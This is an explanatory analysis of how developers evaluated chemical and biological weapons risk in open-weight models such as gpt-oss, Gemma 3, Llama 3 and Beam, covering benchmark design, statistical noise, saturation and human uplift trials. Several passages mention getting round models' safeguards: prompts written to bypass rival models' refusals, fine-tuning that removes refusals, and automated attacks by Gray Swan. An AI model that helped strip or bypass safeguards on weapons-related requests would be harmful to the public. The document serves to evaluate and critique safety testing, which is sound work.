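OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, on four further tests:

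- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on the knowledge needed to work with pathogens that specialists had selected
- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 200 questions on basic laboratory methods
- the Virology Capabilities Test, on troubleshooting, from which they used the 101 questions that don't need images
- World-Class Biology, with 70 open questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have, graded against rubrics

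Each question in the first three tests lists several statements, any number of which may be correct. In the versions Reflection AI later used, each question had four to ten statements, and a model scored only if it picked every correct one and no others. Blind guessing would succeed about one time in 16 at best, so these tests are harder to pass by luck than ordinary multiple-choice tests.

Averaged over the four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. That lead is close to what chance could produce. If the pathogen test had 100 questions, as its 2026 version does, and scores were near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models' averages would be about 7 points, or about 5 if the models tended to miss the same questions.

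Two other things could have widened the gap. OpenAI says the browsing software it used for DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty, and DeepSeek would have scored too low if that software worked badly. DeepSeek may also have refused some questions, whereas OpenAI had trained its own model not to refuse. Refusals can greatly affect scores on these tests. In its account of testing GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, SecureBio reports that two other models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the pathogen and molecular biology tests.

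SecureBio appears not to have published its own account of testing gpt-oss. OpenAI's model card mentions work beyond the four tests, including long biological design tasks, tasks using software tools, and manual probing by specialists. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". OpenAI gives no scores for this extra work.

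SecureBio has since published its findings on some of OpenAI's closed models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model but that SecureBio kept control of its own methods. A similar account would have been more valuable for gpt-oss, because OpenAI couldn't withdraw that model if the tests had missed something.

SecureBio's results suggest that gpt-oss was slightly ahead of the best open model of the time, but SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so it didn't test them. The evidence that newer rivals had caught up comes from OpenAI's internal follow-up tests. METR's review doesn't confirm that finding, because it covered whether fine-tuning could take gpt-oss to High, not how the model compared with its rivals.

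How much capability a model adds beyond existing open models also depends on when it is released. OpenAI's gpt-oss would have added more if it had come out before Kimi K2. A developer whose model is slightly ahead can reduce what it adds, without changing the model, by waiting for a competitor to catch up.

### Did the set-up favour gpt-oss?

In OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could browse the web and had extra training in biology, while the three rival models had neither. OpenAI used specially written prompts to get past the rival models' refusals on the long-form questions, which is less thorough than training the refusals away.

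Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from the rival models. But they argue that most of the differences in how the models were tested favour gpt-oss, so a rival that outperforms it "truly is more capable". This is a good argument where a rival matched or beat gpt-oss. If Kimi K2 can equal the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge without browsing or extra training, it is probably at least as capable on such questions.

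The reply is less useful where gpt-oss led, because an unfair advantage means the true lead may be smaller than measured but doesn't show that there is no lead. On ProtocolQA, the advantage could plausibly explain the whole lead, since the lead was slight and OpenAI had trained its model on a similar task.

The set-up is a weaker explanation for gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench. The extra biology training can't account for the lead, because gpt-oss was significantly ahead without it. Browsing should also have helped less than usual, since the test's protocols aren't online. Some of the lead may still come from the set-up, but it would be surprising if all of it did.

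OpenAI didn't compare the best modified version of gpt-oss with the best modified version of a rival, which is the comparison that would matter to an attacker. Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50% on some test and an unmodified rival scores 45%. If the same fine-tuning would raise the rival's score by 5 points, gpt-oss adds nothing on that test, but if it would raise the score by only 1 point, gpt-oss still leads by 4.

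Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals. People can make both changes to other open models, which gives some reason to expect those models to improve too. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to retrain every model they compared. That is understandable, but retraining just one of them would have given a much better idea of how large the true lead was.

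OpenAI included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what browsing might add. The guide is imperfect because Perplexity hasn't fully disclosed how it built the product, and the comparison wouldn't show the effect of extra biology training.

Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and gpt-oss-20b can run with 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than the 120b model. Even if gpt-oss is no more capable in biology than they are, more people can run and modify it privately.

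gpt-oss-120b's errors could lower its marginal risk, because a novice may struggle to tell which answers to trust. Without browsing, it gave wrong answers 78% of the time on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Wallace and colleagues mention both ease of use and false answers as factors that could affect marginal risk, but they based their estimate on test scores alone.

### When every release is a small step

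Wallace and colleagues warn that many small advances could take open models to the High threshold "even without any clear step change improvements". Imprecise tests can hide those advances. On a test of 100 questions, a ten-point difference between two models scoring near 50% may not be statistically significant. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model is within noise of the best existing one even when it is noticeably better. If the same happens with the next model, the combined improvement may be large.

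Judging a new model only by what it adds to existing open models is persuasive for a single release decision. If a comparable model is already available, withholding the new one protects nobody, and the public loses any good it would have done. But the developers of the existing models may have made the same argument about earlier models, and if each developer does so, nobody ever has to ask whether the current level of capability is acceptable.

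When Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released its Inkling models in 2026, it compared them with existing open models and also tested versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions provided no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and remained comparable to other open models, but it gives no scores. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

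Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capability easier to use, for example because people can customise it or because it handles images and sound. Developers should ask this, and OpenAI's comparison of scores didn't address it. However, Thinking Machines answered it partly by pointing out that models of similar or greater strength were already available to download. This is another marginal argument, so it wouldn't stop harmful capability from rising gradually across successive open releases.

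An absolute limit on capability could stop a series of releases, but only if every developer applied a similar limit and outsiders could check where it lies. OpenAI had such a limit in its High threshold, and it reasonably cites the model's absolute capability as well as rival models' scores when it calls the added risk small.

### Beam's "immaterial" contribution

By late 2026, gpt-oss was itself part of the baseline for newer open models. Reflection AI released the weights of its Beam model on 16 October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*) and published the technical report in November.

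In that report, Reflection AI calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". It rates the risk as "Limited", which it defines partly by comparison with similar open models. The definition sets no maximum level of risk, so if all open models became much more dangerous together, each could still qualify as Limited.

Reflection's main evidence comes from newer versions of SecureBio's four tests. It ran them on Beam and 12 other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, with three attempts at each question.

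| Test | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Beam's rank of 13 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 8th | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 8th | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | Joint 3rd | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 1st | Beam, 61% |

The human references come from specialists, many of whom answered only questions in their own field. Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little, because GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% and three other models scored 60%. Beam ranked eleventh by average score on each of two DNA-design tasks that required software tools. These results support Reflection's claim that Beam, as released, knows about as much as other open models.

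But Reflection doesn't describe biology tests of a version of the model with refusals removed or with extra training. Some of its other evidence depends on refusals, which an attacker could train away. For example, in tests by the security company Gray Swan, automated attacks got the released model to give harmful biological help in fewer than half of the scenarios.

Reflection's comparison also leaves out Muse Spark Open, which Meta released the day before Beam and called the most capable American open model to date, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a biological finding for K3.1 Pro, so there is no developer's claim to compare with Reflection's, but a strong model can raise the baseline even if its developer hasn't assessed the danger.

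Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and they had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total points.

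Reflection acknowledges that the sample is small and the difference isn't statistically significant, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without a model. One high score among ten Kimi users is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Beam refused more requests than Kimi K3 on a separate refusal test, and if it also did so in the trial, refusals may partly explain its low average.

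Reflection tested gpt-oss-120b on the same questions as the newer models, which gives some idea of how much open models have improved since August 2025. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test, so the best was at most about 13 points ahead of gpt-oss. Scores on molecular biology ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%, so the lead there was at most about 16 points. These limits apply to the released models without tools, and Kimi K3.1 Pro or a retrained model might score higher.

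So scores on these two tests have risen moderately, but from a high level, since even gpt-oss scored well above the specialists' reference on both. Comparing open models with each other can't show whether that level was already dangerous.

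## What was tested in chemistry?

Meta, Google and OpenAI all drew conclusions about both chemical and biological weapons. But none published a score from a chemical-risk test for Llama 3, Gemma 3 or gpt-oss, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have run one. The table compares their evidence with what Reflection AI reported for Beam in 2026.

| Release | Biology | Chemistry | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|---|
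| Llama 3 | Attack-planning scenarios | Attack-planning scenarios | None published |
| Gemma 3 | Multiple-choice questions | Closed-ended questions on chemical hazards | None published |
| gpt-oss | Five question sets, SecureBio's tests, extra training in biology | No test reported | None |
| Beam | Seven automated tests and a 20-person trial | One public multiple-choice test | 62.4% |

Meta's chemical test was probably the most relevant of the three because its teams had to plan around practical obstacles such as restricted materials, which a quiz on chemistry facts would not test. Meta reported no significant uplift but published no numbers for the chemical scenarios.

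### An unpublished test of chemical hazards

For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used a closed-ended method that it credits to MacKnight and colleagues. The reference lists Macknight, Aung and Gomes with the words "Personal Communication", so the researchers evidently shared the method with Google privately. They don't appear to have published it since.

Gomes is probably Gabe Gomes, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University. Smith (2025), in *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, reports Gomes's view that language models can transform chemical research if people adopt them thoughtfully. So the test may well come from people who know chemistry, but a reader still can't tell what questions it contains, how hard it is or how specialists score on it.

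The best clue is in *Gemini*, which describes more than 360 closed-ended questions about "the different hazards of chemicals" that Google graded without human raters. This may be the same test or an early version of it, although Google doesn't mention MacKnight there.

Google's verdict that Gemma 3's chemical knowledge "is low" could rest either on questions about which substances are toxic or flammable, or on questions about making and handling dangerous substances. The first kind covers much the same ground as the safety sheets that manufacturers supply with chemicals. A model could know all of that without knowing how to make a weapon, and a user could quickly look up anything the model didn't know. The second kind would be far more informative.

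Google has also used specialists less in chemistry than in the other three areas. Specialists didn't grade answers to open-ended questions about chemical risks for the first Gemini models, or in Google's internal tests for *Gemini 2.5*. Google's summary of the Gemini 2.5 results describes the model's "detailed technical knowledge" in the other three areas, but the conclusion that follows covers all four.

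Outside testers partly filled this gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics posed as attackers and tried to get enough information from the model to build a workable plan. The testers then graded the plan for scientific and logistical feasibility within set limits on time and resources. They found that the model often gave accurate information about experiments and problem-solving, but its steps were too broad to enable an attacker.

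This is better evidence than a multiple-choice score, but Google reports one finding for chemistry and biology together, so it isn't clear whether the model was equally vague in both. The testers also used an early version of the model, and Google describes no similar exercise for Gemma 3.

### Why biology alone can't put a model below High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category, and meaningful help with either threat is enough for a High rating. OpenAI therefore didn't need a chemistry test to treat ChatGPT agent as High. But a model is rated below High only if it falls short of that threshold in both biology and chemistry.

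Tests in biology alone can be enough to show that a model has chemical or biological capability, but ruling out both kinds requires testing chemistry too.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High, but all five tests it lists under "Biological and Chemical" are about biology. OpenAI also used expert data on biological risk when it adversarially fine-tuned the model, but doesn't describe any equivalent training in chemistry. Its work therefore gives little idea of what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model on chemical material.

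The most likely reason is that OpenAI considers biology the more serious danger. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it expects future models to reach High "in biology". It mentions predicting chemical reactions only as one of several skills that could help someone create a biological threat.

Testing biology first is sensible because, unlike chemicals, some biological agents can spread from person to person, so the worst biological attack could be far larger. But that difference isn't evidence about how much gpt-oss could help with chemistry. OpenAI could have limited its conclusion to biology, as it did when it claimed that the release wouldn't significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

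gpt-oss was also likely to know a lot of chemistry. At its highest reasoning setting and without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond. That is nearly twice the score of Gemma 3 27B, which Google had tested because of its progress in science.

### What WMDP-Chem can show

WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, was publicly available before all of these releases except the earliest Gemma models. It has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

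The topics range from general chemistry to obtaining, making, purifying, analysing and using dangerous substances. The question-writers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish, so the test covers knowledge that leads up to making a weapon or is closely related to it. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) notes that researchers also use the test to develop "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

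Reflection AI ran the test on Beam and other models by giving each model a question and its four options. It counted as the answer whichever letter from A to D the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text. Because the models didn't write anything, they couldn't refuse, so refusals couldn't be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. They also couldn't reason before answering, so the scores may understate what a reasoning model would get right in normal use.

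Amazon has published WMDP-Chem scores for three closed models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's best result across several reasoning settings. Amazon's scores aren't strictly comparable with Reflection's.

The last column applies the same correction for guessing as for GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Who tested it | WMDP-Chem score | Chance-adjusted score |
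|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Reflection AI | 78.2% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | Reflection AI | 77% | 69% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 62.4% | 50% |
| Lowest-scoring model | Reflection AI | 58.6% | 45% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Amazon | 71% | 61% |
| Nova Premier | Amazon | 66% | 55% |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Amazon | 63% | 51% |

The models Reflection names for its biology comparison include gpt-oss-120b but no Llama or Gemma model. If Reflection used the same models for chemistry, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 58.6%. This would be the closest thing to a published chemical-risk score for any of the three releases, and it comes from another company more than a year after OpenAI released the model.

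Reflection cautions that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability", but its conclusion is less careful. It calls Beam's capabilities on the test "limited" and says that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP-Chem can't establish the second claim because its questions exclude the most sensitive information, so the test can't detect whether a model has that knowledge.

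The test better supports Reflection's claim that Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open models. Beam scored about 16 points below GLM-5.3, and with 408 questions the 95% margin of error on each score is only 4 or 5 points. Reflection also relies on outside testing and the practical barriers to making a weapon.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that every frontier model it tested significantly outscored human experts on WMDP-Chem, so comparing models with people on this test is no longer very useful. The paper takes the result as a sign of "widespread access to dual-use chemical knowledge", which is reasonable as a claim about factual knowledge. But a test that all the strong models pass can't show which of them would help a novice most.

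That study also found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of harmful chemical requests, and it was the only model whose behaviour the team considered appropriate. This refusal rate doesn't show what the model knew.

Amazon has another chemical test with a similar problem. Krishna and colleagues describe questions about 105 chemicals, which a model must identify from images of their structures. It must answer safe questions correctly and refuse dangerous ones. The test is useful for judging a product, but a single accuracy figure combines the model's chemical knowledge with its tendency to refuse.

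### Can a biological result stand in for a chemical one?

Biology tests measure some skills that probably also help in chemistry, such as reading papers well, reasoning carefully and working out why an experiment failed. Much of the planning for an attack also depends little on the type of weapon.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study, used the same pool of 32 operational experts for all four kinds of weapon but recruited separate technical experts for chemistry and biology, 12 for each. The team evidently thought that a specialist in one field couldn't simply grade the science in the other.

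Test scores can also differ between the subjects. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite beat the older Nova 1.0 Pro by 8 points on WMDP-Chem, while the two tied at about 82% on the benchmark's biology part. The margin of error on the chemistry gap is about 6 points, so the gain is probably real, although reporting the best of several settings may have inflated it. The biology scores alone would not have shown any improvement in the newer model.

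Even if models' biology and chemistry scores were strongly correlated, a model's biology score would leave a lot of uncertainty about its chemistry score. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of chemistry scores among models with the same biology score would still be √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of what it is among all models.

Differences also appear when people use the models. The Amazon-led team found uplift for radiological weapons, which tests of biology alone would have missed.

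Chemical and biological attacks also involve different practical obstacles. A biological agent can reproduce, but someone planning a chemical attack has to buy or make the whole quantity. Biological work involves keeping material alive and uncontaminated, while chemical work involves different equipment, dangers and ways of going wrong. A model's skill at finding faults in a biological procedure is therefore only indirect evidence about its skill with a chemical one.

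Getting materials may be an especially large obstacle in chemistry. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of how chemists use these models, notes that regulators tightly control the supply of starting materials for some chemical weapons. If supply stops most attackers, a model that knows a lot of chemistry might add little danger.

That is a serious argument for low chemical risk, but it depends on how well the controls work, which neither a biology test nor WMDP-Chem can measure. A developer that relies on the argument should say so and should check whether its model helps people get around practical obstacles, an issue that Meta's scenarios at least raised.

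A biology result is most useful as a stand-in for a chemistry result when it is far from the level that would cause concern. If Gemma 3's biological knowledge was low, its chemical knowledge probably was too, since the model was also weak on general science questions. The inference is much less reliable for gpt-oss, which came close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology and did very well on GPQA Diamond. If gpt-oss was modestly better at chemistry than at biology, a chemistry result could have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

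OpenAI's choice of training data might even have created such an advantage, because the company reports halving some biology datasets but mentions no such cut in chemistry. The effect may be small, though, since the biology cuts seem to have made little difference.

OpenAI could have resolved much of this uncertainty at modest cost. WMDP-Chem, which is free and runs automatically, would have given a rough comparison with other models. For a more demanding test, OpenAI could have asked chemists to help build a chemistry version of TroubleshootingBench.

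## What do public biology tests measure, and how did the released models score on them?

Google and Meta did not publish scores for how much Gemma 3 and Llama 3 know about dangerous biology, but outside researchers can check part of what the companies said by running public tests on the models. One group tested small versions of both. Faults in the test probably account for a good part of their high scores.

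### Four public tests

| Test | Size | Format | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 questions | Pick one of four options | 25% from blind guessing |
| LAB-Bench | 108 questions in its ProtocolQA part | Pick one option | 42% for the median expert, on OpenAI's open-ended version |
| BioLP-bench | 800 items based on 11 protocols | Find and correct a mistake, in an open answer | 38.4% for human experts |
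| Virology Capabilities Test | 350 questions in the version OpenAI used | Usually, pick every correct statement | 22.1% for expert virologists |

WMDP-Bio is the biology counterpart of WMDP-Chem. *The WMDP Benchmark* withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to check the public ones. It tested two open models on both sets, before and after trying to erase the models' hazardous knowledge. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This suggests that scores on the public questions are a reasonable indicator of knowledge of more sensitive facts, though two models are limited evidence.

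LAB-Bench tests AI research assistants, with sections on DNA sequences, figures and laboratory protocols. BioLP-bench also uses common protocols, but the model has to find the mistake in each protocol without a list of options.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) think the Virology Capabilities Test is much more informative about danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The test's questions cover practical problems in virology, and their writers tried to choose ones that a web search wouldn't answer. Ho and Berg think WMDP questions often read more like a science quiz.

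### From a quiz question to a real problem

Suppose a test about baking included this question:

> Which gas does yeast give off to make bread rise? (a) oxygen (b) carbon dioxide (c) nitrogen (d) methane

Anyone who remembers school biology can answer it. An open troubleshooting question on the same subject is harder:

> A baker stirs dried yeast into water just off the boil, adds flour and salt, kneads for ten minutes and leaves the dough in a warm room for two hours. It doesn't rise. What should the baker change?

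Here the model has to work out that the important detail is the water temperature, which was high enough to kill the yeast. The question becomes much easier if the test-writer adds four options. Three might be "less salt", "more flour" and "longer kneading", and the fourth "cooler water, because near-boiling water kills yeast before it can make any gas". Someone who has never baked could pick the fourth because it is the longest and the only one that gives a reason.

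A real baker may be harder to help than any of these questions suggests, because they might not think to mention the water.

Amazon's closed model Nova Premier fits this pattern. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* reports scores of 84% on WMDP-Bio, 48% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA and 23% on BioLP-bench. These tests differ in subject matter as well as format, so the drop can't all be attributed to format. Nova Premier beat Amazon's previous model, Nova Pro, by 2 points on WMDP-Bio, 14 on ProtocolQA and 13 on BioLP-bench, so WMDP-Bio alone would have missed most of the improvement.

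### Outside scores for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) mainly examined whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. For comparison with their own models, the researchers ran WMDP-Bio on several open models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | 1,076 questions, options not shown together |
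|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, pre-trained only | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| The researchers' own 6.9B model, unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

For the last column, the researchers presented each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each one, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

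Reflection AI's scores for gpt-oss-120b on SecureBio's tests also come from outside OpenAI, but those tests are harder and graded differently, so the scores don't belong in the same table as the other outside results.

### How much of the score is guesswork?

O'Brien and colleagues report that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also gave three larger open models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B, a later member of Meta's Llama 3 family, still got 54.7% right, and the other two got 51.4% and 50.1%. Gemma 3 4B Instruct, which was given the questions, scored only about 9 points higher than Llama 3.3 did without them.

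All three models guessed the same 405 answers correctly, so the researchers set those questions aside. Based on the published numbers, Llama 3.3 got about 696 answers right in total. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 correct out of the remaining 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. The remaining questions are therefore much harder to guess, though models can still guess some of them.

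However, a model can sometimes use real knowledge to answer correctly without seeing the question. If one option is a true statement about viruses and the other three are false, a model that knows virology can pick the true one. Some of the 405 questions may therefore have tested real knowledge. The full set probably overstates what these models know, but removing all 405 questions may make them look less knowledgeable than they are.

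Leaked questions are another possible source of inflated scores. WMDP has been public since March 2024 and Gemma 3 came out a year later, so Google's training data could have included some of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 for the guessing experiment partly because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain its 54.7% score.

### Do the scores fit what Google and Meta said?

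Google called Gemma 3's knowledge of these risks "low". After the earlier correction for guessing, Gemma 3 4B Instruct scores 52% on all the WMDP-Bio questions, 38% on the 868 that are harder to guess, and 17% when the options don't appear together. A reader could reasonably call 52% moderate and 17% low, although both scores are for the same model and largely the same questions.

The closed model Grok 4 scored 87% on WMDP-Bio in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), or 83% after the correction. Gemma 3 4B scored clearly lower, but still well above chance. The comparison is only rough, because xAI ran its own test and the set-ups may differ.

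These scores don't contradict Google's conclusion, because its private questions may have been harder or less guessable than WMDP-Bio. They don't confirm it either, because the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 probably knows more than the 4B one. Google could have removed much of the doubt by publishing a WMDP-Bio score for each size of Gemma 3 next to its private result.

Meta's conclusion was about uplift, so a knowledge test is less direct evidence about it. Llama 3.1 8B got 72% of the questions right, and the 70B and 405B versions that Meta used in its planning exercise very likely knew more. If those models didn't help the teams, the reason probably wasn't that the models lacked basic biology knowledge. But Meta's control teams could use the internet to look up much of what WMDP-Bio covers. A model can know such facts and still add little to what people can find with a search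 engine, so the scores are compatible with Meta's finding.

### Would a low score stay low?

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' training data to remove text on dangerous biology, then tested whether giving the models documents or training them further could raise their scores.

The researchers built a set of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models answered well with the abstract and much worse without it. But the researchers note that a person who can find the information may not need the model, so the uplift could still be small.

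Further training made less difference to the filtered models, which still did poorly on WMDP-Bio after up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. When the researchers instead tried to suppress the knowledge after the original training, further training on even ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid the effect. None of the defences held when the researchers combined biology training with supplied documents.

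A low score is more reassuring if the developer can show that the model never learned the material. Google and OpenAI both describe some filtering of training data, but O'Brien and colleagues criticize developers who mention filtering for not giving precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Their own models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.

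### Tests that models have outgrown

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. They found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, meaning the best models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The Virology Capabilities Test was the exception among the three most common public tests.

Models soon outscored experts on this test. In August, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only questions through its API and 71% on its website, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. Grok 4 also beat the human score on BioLP-bench, with 47% through the API and 44% on the website. In Reflection AI's later tests, even open models such as Beam scored more than twice as high as the virologists.

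Once ordinary open models outscore experts on a test, a developer can't use that test to show that its model falls short of experts. Saturated tests are still somewhat useful for tracking progress and for evaluating small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which have plenty of room to score higher. A later model card from xAI still has sections on the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP and LAB-Bench.

### What does it mean to beat the experts?

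The virologists' score of 22.1% looks very low, especially since, according to Ho and Berg, the virologists had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities. The all-or-nothing marking may partly explain the score, and the questions are also hard.

People who score 22% on this test work as virologists. In their work they can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or look down a microscope, and the test measures none of this. A model that scores 60% is better than they are at answering difficult written questions in one attempt. That is useful but only part of the job, so the model isn't nearly three times as good at virology.

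The human score also depends on the version of the test. The human average on OpenAI's version was 40%, so a model that scored 35% would be below that average but well above the expert average from the other version.

Panels also differ in how well their members' expertise matches the questions. A plant geneticist might qualify as a biology expert but know little about animal viruses. The Virology Capabilities Test matches people to questions in their own field. This makes the comparison fairer to the experts, and it means that no single person has to cover the whole test, whereas the model does.

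Grading is a further problem with open questions. BioLP-bench uses a language model to grade answers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND tried automatic grading on instructions for common laboratory procedures. They concluded that they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy to say how well it worked. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the grader, especially if two companies used different graders.

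### Do high scores lead to practical help?

A model could do well on these tests and still be of little use to a novice, for at least two reasons. The novice may not be able to get good answers from it, or good answers may not be enough to make an experiment work.

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues mostly tests whether novices can get answers from language models. Ten people without a science background worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, typically one each. The questions came from existing benchmarks, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Access to language models made the novices about four times as accurate, so they could evidently get much of the relevant information out of the models. But with only ten novices,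 a few unusually good or bad users could have changed the result a lot.

This study can't show whether the answers would have worked in a laboratory, because the benchmark questions were themselves the measure of success.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to testing whether high scores lead to practical help. They chose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI partly because these did well on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of DNA-cloning questions. The versions they used had no safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, with written goals but no instructions. If high scores led directly to practical help, the group with models should have done much better than the group without them.

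Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted, on average, that 27% of people with access to models would complete the main sequence of tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from the models.

The results for individual tasks suggest where test scores stop predicting how much a model helps. Models seemed to help people grow cells. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for this task.

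People with models had more trouble when they needed to join pieces of DNA, because the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. They first requested materials sooner than people without models, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a bad answer. Some participants also made limited use of the models' features, and four in ten never uploaded a picture. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so using the models more might not have been enough. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

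Even an accurate answer can leave out something a novice needs. Three specialists scored each of Amazon Nova Premier's answers to open-ended questions, none copied from WMDP. The answers the model gave directly averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness.

All this is good evidence that test scores alone are a poor guide to how much a novice will achieve, though they may still have some predictive value. Hong and colleagues let everyone in the model group switch freely between models, so their trial couldn't show whether higher-scoring models help more. To test that, researchers would have to give different groups models with clearly different scores and compare the groups' results. An open-weight developer could do this with two sizes of the same model.

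### Do assessments understate or overstate the danger?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) published the RAND dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They think safety assessments have been too reassuring. They identify "elements of success" in developing a biological weapon, such as getting materials and carrying out technical procedures, that a language model can describe in words. They questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through a demanding laboratory procedure. RAND's summary goes further, describing the models as "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

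If their assessment of the answers is right, the largest Llama 3 model could produce accurate and connected instructions, which a multiple-choice score can't establish. But accurate instructions don't show that people could use them to complete the work. Participants in the laboratory trial had newer and generally stronger models than these, and very few completed the main sequence.

Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that a motivated attacker would persist longer than a paid volunteer with eight weeks and no one to ask for help. Hong and colleagues agree that their trial may understate what more skilled users of models could achieve.

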